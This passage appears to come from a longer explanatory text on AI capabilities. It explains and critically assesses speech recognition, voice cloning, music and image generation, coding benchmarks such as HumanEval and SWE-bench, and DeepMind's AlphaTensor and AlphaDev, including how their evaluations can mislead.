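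The fault is clearest in audio without speech. The correct transcript is empty, so the word error rate, which divides by the transcript's length, is undefined. Barański and colleagues studied this case in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The large-v3 version of Whisper, from late 2023, produced text for 40.3% of their non-speech recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The same phrases recurred so often that Barański and colleagues could list them and delete them automatically.

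Developers can reduce the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) is a fine-tuned version of Whisper. Its developers ran it on the AphasiaBank recordings from the 2024 study and found no harmful inventions, although it fell into repetitive loops on ten of them. This was their own test, on recordings that researchers had already identified as troublesome.

### Transcription in 2026

Whisper is no longer the most accurate speech recogniser. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026.

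| Test | Best system | Its error rate | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English clips of up to about 30 seconds | Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 7.44% |
| Longer English recordings | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.32% | 11.2% |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.67% | 4.81% |

These averages come from a different mix of recordings than OpenAI's, so 7.44% cannot be compared with the earlier 12.8% to measure progress. Within the ranking, the best system makes about a quarter fewer errors than Whisper on short clips and a third fewer on long ones. That improvement is steady but much smaller than the gap between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper covers 99 languages, while the leader on short English clips covers 14. About a third of the open models in the ranking reuse part of Whisper's design.

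Srivastav and colleagues run the test scripts themselves and publish them, but they can't rule out that some models were trained on the test recordings. Several of the people who made the ranking also work for companies with models in it.

### Turning sound into tokens

A transformer can generate speech the way it generates text, but only once the sound has been converted into a manageable sequence of tokens. Raw audio is far too long, because ten seconds of speech at 24,000 samples a second is a sequence of 240,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values.

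Developers solved this with neural codecs, networks built to compress sound for transmission. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used one called EnCodec, which condenses each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes. The first code is the closest match from a list of 1,024 typical sounds. The second, from another list of 1,024, describes the error left by the first, and each later code describes the error that still remains. The early codes carry broad features such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail. A second of speech becomes 75 × 8 = 600 codes, about a sixty-fourth of the original data, and a decoder can turn them back into sound.

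VALL-E, the Microsoft system that Wang and colleagues built on this codec, can imitate a voice from a three-second sample. It needs the sample, its transcript, and the new sentence. One transformer receives the speech sounds of both texts, followed by the first-level codes of the sample, and continues the sequence. Since the recording so far is in one person's voice, the most likely continuation is the new sentence in that voice. Few-shot prompting works the same way in text. A second transformer then fills in the other seven levels of code, one level at a time. When the researchers withheld the sample's codes from the first transformer, an automatic score for similarity to the speaker's voice fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

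VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, at least a hundred times as much data as earlier systems had used. The recordings had no transcripts, so a speech recogniser produced them. VALL-E also copies the room echo and emotion in the voice sample, though nobody trained it specifically to do either.

### How listeners judged cloned voices

Wang and colleagues paid native speakers to rate how closely recordings of 40 LibriSpeech sentences resembled the target speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 4.38, compared with 4.5 for real recordings of the speaker and 3.45 for the best earlier system. Listeners also compared naturalness side by side, on a scale from −3 to 3, and rated real speech 0.17 higher than VALL-E.

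On VCTK, a set of recordings by speakers with varied accents, VALL-E scored 0.04 higher than the real recordings for naturalness, a difference too small to mean anything. The researchers note that some of the real recordings were noisy and that the sentences were short. VALL-E's speech resembled the speaker clearly less than the real recordings did, scoring 3.81 compared with 4.29, probably because the audiobook readers in its training data do not cover many accents.

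Only 12 people rated naturalness and 6 rated resemblance, and all of them heard short sentences in a reading voice. The tests show that VALL-E was a large improvement on its predecessor, but they provide little evidence about whether a cloned voice could stay convincing through a long, emotional phone call.

*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) claimed "human parity" for VALL-E's successor. Twenty listeners rated 40 LibriSpeech sentences, and the system scored 0.033 above real speech for naturalness. For resemblance to the speaker, it scored 4.61, while the speaker's own recordings scored 4.13. Since a copy can't be more like someone than that person is, the likely explanation is that listeners compared everything with one sample, and the clone reproduces that sample's tone and background while a real speaker varies from one sentence to the next. Chen and colleagues say that their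 claim rests only on LibriSpeech and VCTK, a limit that the word "parity" tends to obscure.

In 2025, Nadine Lavan and colleagues reported a more independent test in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Listeners judged commercial voice clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. They judged synthetic voices that were not modelled on a particular person to be human only 41% of the time. The test again used short clips, but the voices came from products that anyone could buy.

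### Spoken dialogue

In early voice assistants, a recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model composed a reply, and a synthesiser read it out. This was slow, and the transcription discarded tone of voice. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's voice mode with GPT-4 took 5.4 seconds on average to respond. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, handled both audio input and output in a single network and cut the average to 0.32 seconds, about the pace of human conversation. In the same year, the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, which can listen while speaking, so users can interrupt it.

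Speed came with somewhat weaker reasoning. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, OpenAI reported 65.6% for its December 2024 speech model and 82.8% for its August 2025 model. These are the company's own figures, and answering one clear question at a time is easier than following a real conversation in which people hesitate and talk over each other.

### Music from a description

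Music is harder to generate than speech because it needs structure over minutes, and few recordings have good written descriptions. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) tackled both problems with Google's MusicLM, which they trained on 280,000 hours of music without captions.

MusicLM relies on a separate network, MuLan, which gives a piece of music and a matching description similar sets of numbers. During training, MusicLM received MuLan's numbers for the music and learned to produce music that fits them. When a user types "a calming violin melody", the system uses MuLan's numbers for that text instead.

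MusicLM works from coarse to fine. One transformer generates 25 tokens per second of audio to lay out melody and rhythm, and others expand them into 600 codec tokens per second that encode the sound itself. For longer pieces, the system repeatedly uses the last 15 seconds to generate the next 15, which yielded clips of up to five minutes. The output has 24,000 samples per second, enough for frequencies up to 12 kHz. A compact disc reaches about 22 kHz, so cymbals and other bright sounds lose some of their treble in MusicLM's output.

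In the main listening test, people read a description, heard two ten-second clips and chose the one that fitted it better. The clips came from MusicLM, two earlier systems, and the real recordings that musicians had written the descriptions for. Each of these four sources appeared in 600 comparisons.

| Source | Comparisons won, of 600 |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 472 |
| MusicLM | 312 |
| Riffusion | 158 |
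| Mubert | 97 |

MusicLM was clearly the best of the three generators at matching the descriptions, but the result doesn't show whether its music was good, because the researchers told raters to ignore sound quality and used an automatic score to measure it instead. The ten-second clips were also too short to test the claim that attracted most attention, that the music stays coherent for minutes. The real recordings had an advantage because the descriptions were written about them.

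The researchers also checked whether MusicLM was reproducing its training data. Even when they gave it the first ten seconds of a training piece, its structural tokens for the next five seconds matched the original exactly in fewer than 0.2% of cases. About 1% of examples matched approximately, mostly in repetitive passages.

Google initially said it had no plans to release MusicLM, but opened it to public testers in May 2023. A month later Meta published MusicGen, which anyone could download. It used a single transformer instead of MusicLM's chain of them and was trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music. The company Suno offered ordinary users a service that turns a sentence into a complete song with lyrics and vocals.

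### How diffusion makes a picture

Riffusion, one of the systems that MusicLM beat, is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures of spectrograms. It generates new spectrograms, which are then converted into sound. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, the best-known image generators of 2022, all rely on a method called diffusion.

Training starts with a real picture and its caption. A program mixes the picture with random noise, like the static on an old television:

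noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

When a is close to 1, the picture is almost clean. At a = 0.25, the picture is at half strength and the noise is at 87%. Near zero, only noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the added noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static and a caption. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the process repeats tens or hundreds of times. Many small steps work better than one large one because the same static could have come from countless pictures, and a network that removed all the noise at once would produce a blurred average of them. Small steps allow the overall layout to form first and the details later.

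Developers also exaggerate the effect of the caption. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the caption and without it, and the program uses

prediction = without + w × (with − without)

With w above 1, the picture follows the caption more closely, at the price of less variety.

The three generators differ mainly in the steps before and after this process. DALL-E 2 first converts the caption into numbers that describe a suitable picture, using a network called CLIP that does for images what MuLan does for music. Imagen interprets the caption with a large language model trained only on text, then draws a tiny picture that two further diffusion models enlarge. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture with 48 times fewer numbers, which reduced the computation enough for it to run on a good home computer.

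### How testers judged the image generators

The standard automatic score for generated images was the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network extracts features from thousands of real and generated pictures, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of features are, so lower is better. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, OpenAI reported 10.39 for DALL-E 2 and Google reported 7.27 for Imagen. A forerunner of Stable Diffusion scored 12.63. Because the score compares whole collections, it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its caption.

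Human judges gave more informative answers. Google showed them an Imagen picture beside the real photograph with the same caption and asked which was more realistic. They chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The rate rose to 43.9% when captions that mentioned people were excluded, so Imagen was particularly weak at depicting people.

OpenAI compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, its own earlier image generator. Judges found DALL-E 2's pictures more realistic 48.9% of the time and more varied 70.5% of the time. DALL-E 2 therefore seemed like a leap to the public in April 2022 partly because people were seeing such pictures for the first time.

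Google also wrote a set of 200 difficult prompts, called DrawBench, to test skills such as counting, spelling and positioning objects. Judges preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on it, but Google had chosen both the prompts and the models to compare. In 2023 a Stanford team ran 26 image generators through a common set of tests covering 12 qualities, including realism, originality and bias, and found that no model was best at all of them.

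### Blind tests of music and pictures

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could tell which of two songs a machine had made, rather than which they preferred. The study paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. In June and July 2025, 308 listeners each judged four pairs. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as machine-made were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the songs were similar in style, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Comparing similar songs seems to make the oddities of a synthetic voice easier to notice.

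Those percentages overstate how well listeners did, because they exclude answers that both songs were artificial, that neither was, or that the listener couldn't tell. Such answers made up 43% of the total, and only about a third of all answers identified the right song. However, half of the listeners who gave their background had little or no experience of playing an instrument, and those with over ten years of practice did better. The Suno songs were also ones that users had thought worth sharing. The experiment shows that ordinary listeners can mistake a good generated song for an independent artist's work, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the best professionals.

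*Melody or Machine* (2025) reports a blind vote in which people chose the more realistic-sounding of two songs. Songs from two generators ranked above human ones. As with GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test, this ranking shows what people expect of a human, not that the generated songs were better music.

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) describes the largest recent test with pictures, an online quiz by Microsoft researchers. More than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images one at a time and were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. The AI-generated pictures came from several generators, and the score depends on which pictures the testers choose, so 62% is not a general measure of how well people detect AI images or how convincing the technology is.

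## Writing computer programs

A language model writes a program as it writes prose, one token at a time. Code is easier to grade than an essay or a song because a tester can run it on inputs with known answers. Programmers call each such check a unit test.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) established the approach at OpenAI in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. The result was Codex, whose descendants powered the coding assistant Copilot.

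The researchers tested Codex on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short exercises that they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems. Each exercise gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. In one, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. The model writes the rest of the function, which must pass every unit test for that exercise (7.7 on average).

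### Counting the attempts

Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them. Both figures are values of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Extra attempts help most on hard exercises. In one that involved unscrambling text, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, which implies about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

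To estimate pass@k for an exercise, testers generate n programs, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no working program. If 2 of 10 programs work, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, 56 include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all exercises.

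Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ from the 20% success rate gives only 67%. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once. Chen and colleagues avoided this bias by using the formula above, with 200 programs per exercise.

The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), a later Codex model leads a version of Meta's Code Llama by 47.0% to 43.3% with one attempt, but Code Llama leads by 94.1% to 92.1% with 100. A high pass@100 can also overstate a model's usefulness, because someone still has to find the working program. Chen and colleagues had an improved Codex make 100 attempts at each exercise. Submitting only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the exercises, while using the unit tests to choose solved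 77.5%.

GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, according to OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI specified that the prompt contained no worked examples but not how many attempts the model was allowed, and AI Impacts repeats the figure without that number. Readers usually take it to be pass@1, the success rate with one attempt per problem. The best earlier result in OpenAI's table was 65.8%, from GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method that generates tests and uses them to choose among many attempts. GPT-3.5 alone scored 48.1%, so adding CodeT raised its score by 17.7 points, almost as much as the 18.9-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

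HumanEval is also easy by programmers' standards. On LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

### AlphaCode's million attempts

Entrants in programming contests must devise algorithms as well as write code. They have about three hours to solve several problems, each presented as a story, and their programs must be both correct and fast. A server runs each submission on hidden tests and penalises those that fail. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind approached these contests by generating a huge number of programs and discarding nearly all of them.

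DeepMind pretrained AlphaCode, a transformer, on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on past contest problems and people's submissions. The training data labelled each submission as correct or incorrect, so the model could learn from wrong ones too. At contest time, DeepMind always prompted it for a correct solution.

For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts included randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied. The system then ran the programs on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them overall and, for roughly one problem in ten, all of them.

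Tens of thousands of programs could still remain, many of them doing the same thing with different code. A second model generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Larger groups are more likely to be correct because incorrect programs tend to vary more in their outputs than correct ones do.

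Generating more programs per problem helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. The system solved 21.0% of the researchers' validation problems with a thousand programs per problem and 34.2% with a million.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a popular programming contest website. The researchers did not enter it live, but submitted its programs to the site's hidden tests and worked out where it would have placed. On average, 54.3% of entrants would have done better. That figure assumes a certain speed, because contestants lose points for time and AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips it uses. The figure would be 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the maximum penalty.

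The researchers also estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suggest that AlphaCode ranks higher among these users than among the entrants in a given contest because stronger programmers compete more often. As with GPT-4's bar exam result, the percentile depends on the comparison group. It is fair to say that AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contest entrant. The contest results are more convincing than most company benchmarks because they used hidden tests and recent problems.

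In December 2023, Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode2 Tech Report* estimated that AlphaCode 2, a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini, performed at the 85th percentile of human competitors. The new system solved 43% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. According to TechCrunch, the test covered 77 problems from 12 contests, so the improvement amounts to about 14 problems.

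AI has since reached the top of contest programming. In August 2025, an OpenAI system won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where only 5 of 330 human contestants placed ahead of it, according to The Decoder. A month later, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reported that Google's model had solved a problem that no university team solved.

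### Fixing real software

Professional programmers mostly change large existing programs, often in response to a vague complaint, and rarely write a new program from a complete description. On GitHub, users report such complaints as issues, and programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this work into a benchmark. From about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, they kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the human fix. Its fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix adds or removes 33.

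In October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues, or about 45. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 1.31%.

The models could not explore the project or run its code, and saw only the files that a keyword search had selected. In the setting that gave Claude 2 its best score, the search found none of the files changed in the human fix for about 65% of issues. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied those files directly, the score rose to 4.8%, and to 5.9% when they also hid most of the irrelevant code. Poor search explains part of the low score, but Claude 2 still failed on more than nine in ten issues when it had the right files.

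### Two benchmarks retired

SWE-bench had faults, such as vague issues and tests that rejected valid fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 issues. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers reviewed issues for the selection, with three checking each one. Epoch AI runs models on the benchmark as agents, which search the project, edit files and run commands in a loop.

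OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Comparing this with Claude 2's 1.96% would exaggerate how much the models improved, because the later models worked on cleaner issues and had tools that Claude 2 lacked.

To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the issue, such as a particular function name, while others checked for separate features. Because OpenAI had selected hard issues, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty issues were about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.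 If all 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced the parameter, so the model had probably learned the answer in training. OpenAI then tested models from three companies for contamination, and all could reproduce fixes or exact details for some issues. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an issue's identification number.

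OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

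If only 70% of the tasks work properly, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some tests accepted incomplete work, and models may have guessed or remembered what the overly strict ones required. The errors can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so nobody can correct it by adding a few points.

### Rebuilding whole programs

OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should build new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting old pull requests. Epoch AI developed one benchmark for this purpose, MirrorCode, with METR, a group that studies how long a task AI can complete. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April 2026, and the full benchmark followed in June.

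In the MirrorCode benchmark, an AI agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the manual and run the original program, but it has no internet access. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these are hidden, according to Epoch AI, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a table of answers. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

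Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The developers estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing it. According to a footnote, even the best AI versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they do not count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

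Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best overall score at 56% on 8 July 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Clark's newsletter (2026).

Most of the original programs are public, so models have probably seen their code in training. Agents rebuilt some programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on others that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for their success. The tasks are also unusually well defined, because the agent can run the original program to check the right output, which a programmer building something new cannot do.

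### More code, but few more releases

A tool can pass all these tests and still have little effect on how much useful software people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's usage records to identify when each adopted an AI tool. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

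The table shows the estimated output of developers using autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, relative to output with none of these tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
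| Releases | 1.3 times |

Leaving out agents that work alone, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, a very large gap. The usual summary compares a 180% rise in commits with the same 30% rise in releases, which is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes those agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly.

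Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both matter equally, this implies

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

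If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more work. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' model links several such stages.

The study did not assign tools at random, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. An earlier experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. But it timed particular tasks, while this study counts output over a much broader group.

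The researchers then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, strongly in some stores and barely in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any store. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

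## Discovering new algorithms

In 2022 and 2023 DeepMind built systems to search for new algorithms, beginning with matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Neural networks, computer graphics and physical simulations all spend much of their running time multiplying matrices, so a faster method would be valuable. Researchers can check such a method with algebra alone, whereas a predicted material needs a laboratory test.

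### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The school method combines each row of the first matrix with each column of the second. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the top-right entry of the result is

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method needs eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his method out like this:

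| Seven products | Four results |
|---|---|
| p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ |
| p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | c₁₂ = p₂ + p₁ |
| p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₂₁ = p₆ + p₃ |
| p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | |
| p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | |
| p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |

In c₁₂, for example, p₁ contributes a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ and p₂ contributes a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The unwanted a₁₁b₂₂ cancels, which leaves the right answer.

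Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs four, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the school method's 64. Every further doubling of the size multiplies the total by seven instead of eight, so matrices with 1,024 rows take about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

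Mathematicians have proved that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, the best known method uses 23, and nobody knows whether 19, 20, 21 or 22 would be enough.

### A game for one player

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced in October 2022, looks for such recipes by playing a single-player game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, first turned matrix multiplication into a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For two 2×2 matrices, A and B, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. A cell contains 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is part of its entry in the result, and 0 otherwise, which gives eight 1s in total.

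Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses which entries of A to combine, which entries of B to combine, and which results receive the product. The game then subtracts that product's effect from the array.

The player loses one point per move, so shorter solutions score higher. The player finishes by reducing every cell to zero, and the moves then form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move.

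The school method clears one cell at a time and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's method finishes in seven, even though its first move makes more cells wrong than it clears. That move adds the product p₁ to both c₁₂ and c₂₂, which clears one cell but makes three others wrong, and the remaining moves repair them.

For 4×4 matrices the array has 4,096 cells, and most interesting sizes offer more than a trillion possible moves at each step. AlphaTensor adapts AlphaZero, the board-game program that learned by self-play. A transformer takes in the array, suggests moves and estimates how many more the player will need, and a search program tries out promising sequences before choosing a move. For extra training data, the researchers made five million arrays with known solutions by picking moves at random and adding up their effects. They trained one network on all sizes up to 5×5 and report that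 training on several sizes improved its performance, which is an example of transfer.

Google DeepMind (2022) points out that AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. It also improved on several records:

| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | Best before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |
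| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 64 | 49 | 49 |

The best-known result, 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, which has just two numbers, 0 and 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 2. Because 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic, any term that appears twice vanishes. A recipe can therefore leave an unwanted 2a₁₁b₁₂ in one of its results and still be correct modulo 2, but it would give wrong answers with ordinary numbers. A recipe that works for ordinary numbers also works modulo 2 if all its coefficients are whole numbers.

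Using fewer multiplications doesn't guarantee a faster program. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for running time on a particular chip. It found algorithms for multiplying 4×4 matrices that ran faster than Strassen's algorithm applied twice. They used just as many multiplications and more additions, but the chip's software could combine their steps more efficiently. Algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on another.

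### Matching AlphaTensor without learning

Within days of AlphaTensor's announcement, two mathematicians in Austria cut its record for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95 (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*). The string of letters in the title is the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 creators.

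They took AlphaTensor's recipe and rewrote it repeatedly without changing its result. Suppose that two products share a factor u. One multiplies u by v and goes into the results w, and the other multiplies u by v′ and goes into w′. Then

u·v·w + u·v′·w′ = u·(v + v′)·w + u·v′·(w′ − w)

Both sides use two multiplications, so one rewrite saves nothing. After many rewrites, though, two products may share two of their three parts, and they can then merge into one. Kauers and Moosbauer also started from the school method for 4×4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, and got down to 47 with an algorithm that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's.

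Nobody found an error in AlphaTensor's recipes, but the replies weaken the case that finding them required deep learning. The 5×5 improvement started from AlphaTensor's recipe. Kauers and Moosbauer got their 4×4 result without building on AlphaTensor's, although they already knew that 47 multiplications were possible, which helps in deciding how long to keep searching. Moosbauer and a colleague later used a related search to reach 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices.

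*Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (Deza, Liu and Khalil, 2023) used constraint programming, in which a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy a list of equations. Every coefficient in the recipe had to be −1, 0 or 1, and every cell of the array supplied an equation. Running on ordinary processors, the solver found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, which matches the record. AlphaTensor handled larger matrices, but it can't prove that a recipe doesn't exist. The solver can in principle prove that no recipe with a given number of multiplications exists within its allowed coefficients.

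Checking AlphaTensor's recipes is also much easier than repeating its search. Sun and Li (2024) tried to reproduce the system in *OpenTensor* and complained of missing source code and many tricks. The one recipe they display multiplies 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, the same number as the school method.

### Sorting very short lists

DeepMind's next system, AlphaDev, searched for ways to sort short lists of numbers. Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described it in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). AlphaDev builds a program one processor instruction at a time and receives a reward for correct sorting and for speed. Programs that sort such short lists are easy to test completely. Three numbers have only 13 orderings, counting ties, so a program that only compares and moves them is correct if it sorts all 13 correctly.

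AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers uses 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark, and its program for five uses 42 instead of 46. AlphaDev found no improvement for four. The existing program for three numbers computes the smallest of A, B and C after an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C. AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B, which must be the same number.

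The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added new sorting routines based on this work to their C++ library. DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Programs usually sort a long list by dividing it into shorter ones, so the routines for very short lists account for only part of the sorting time.

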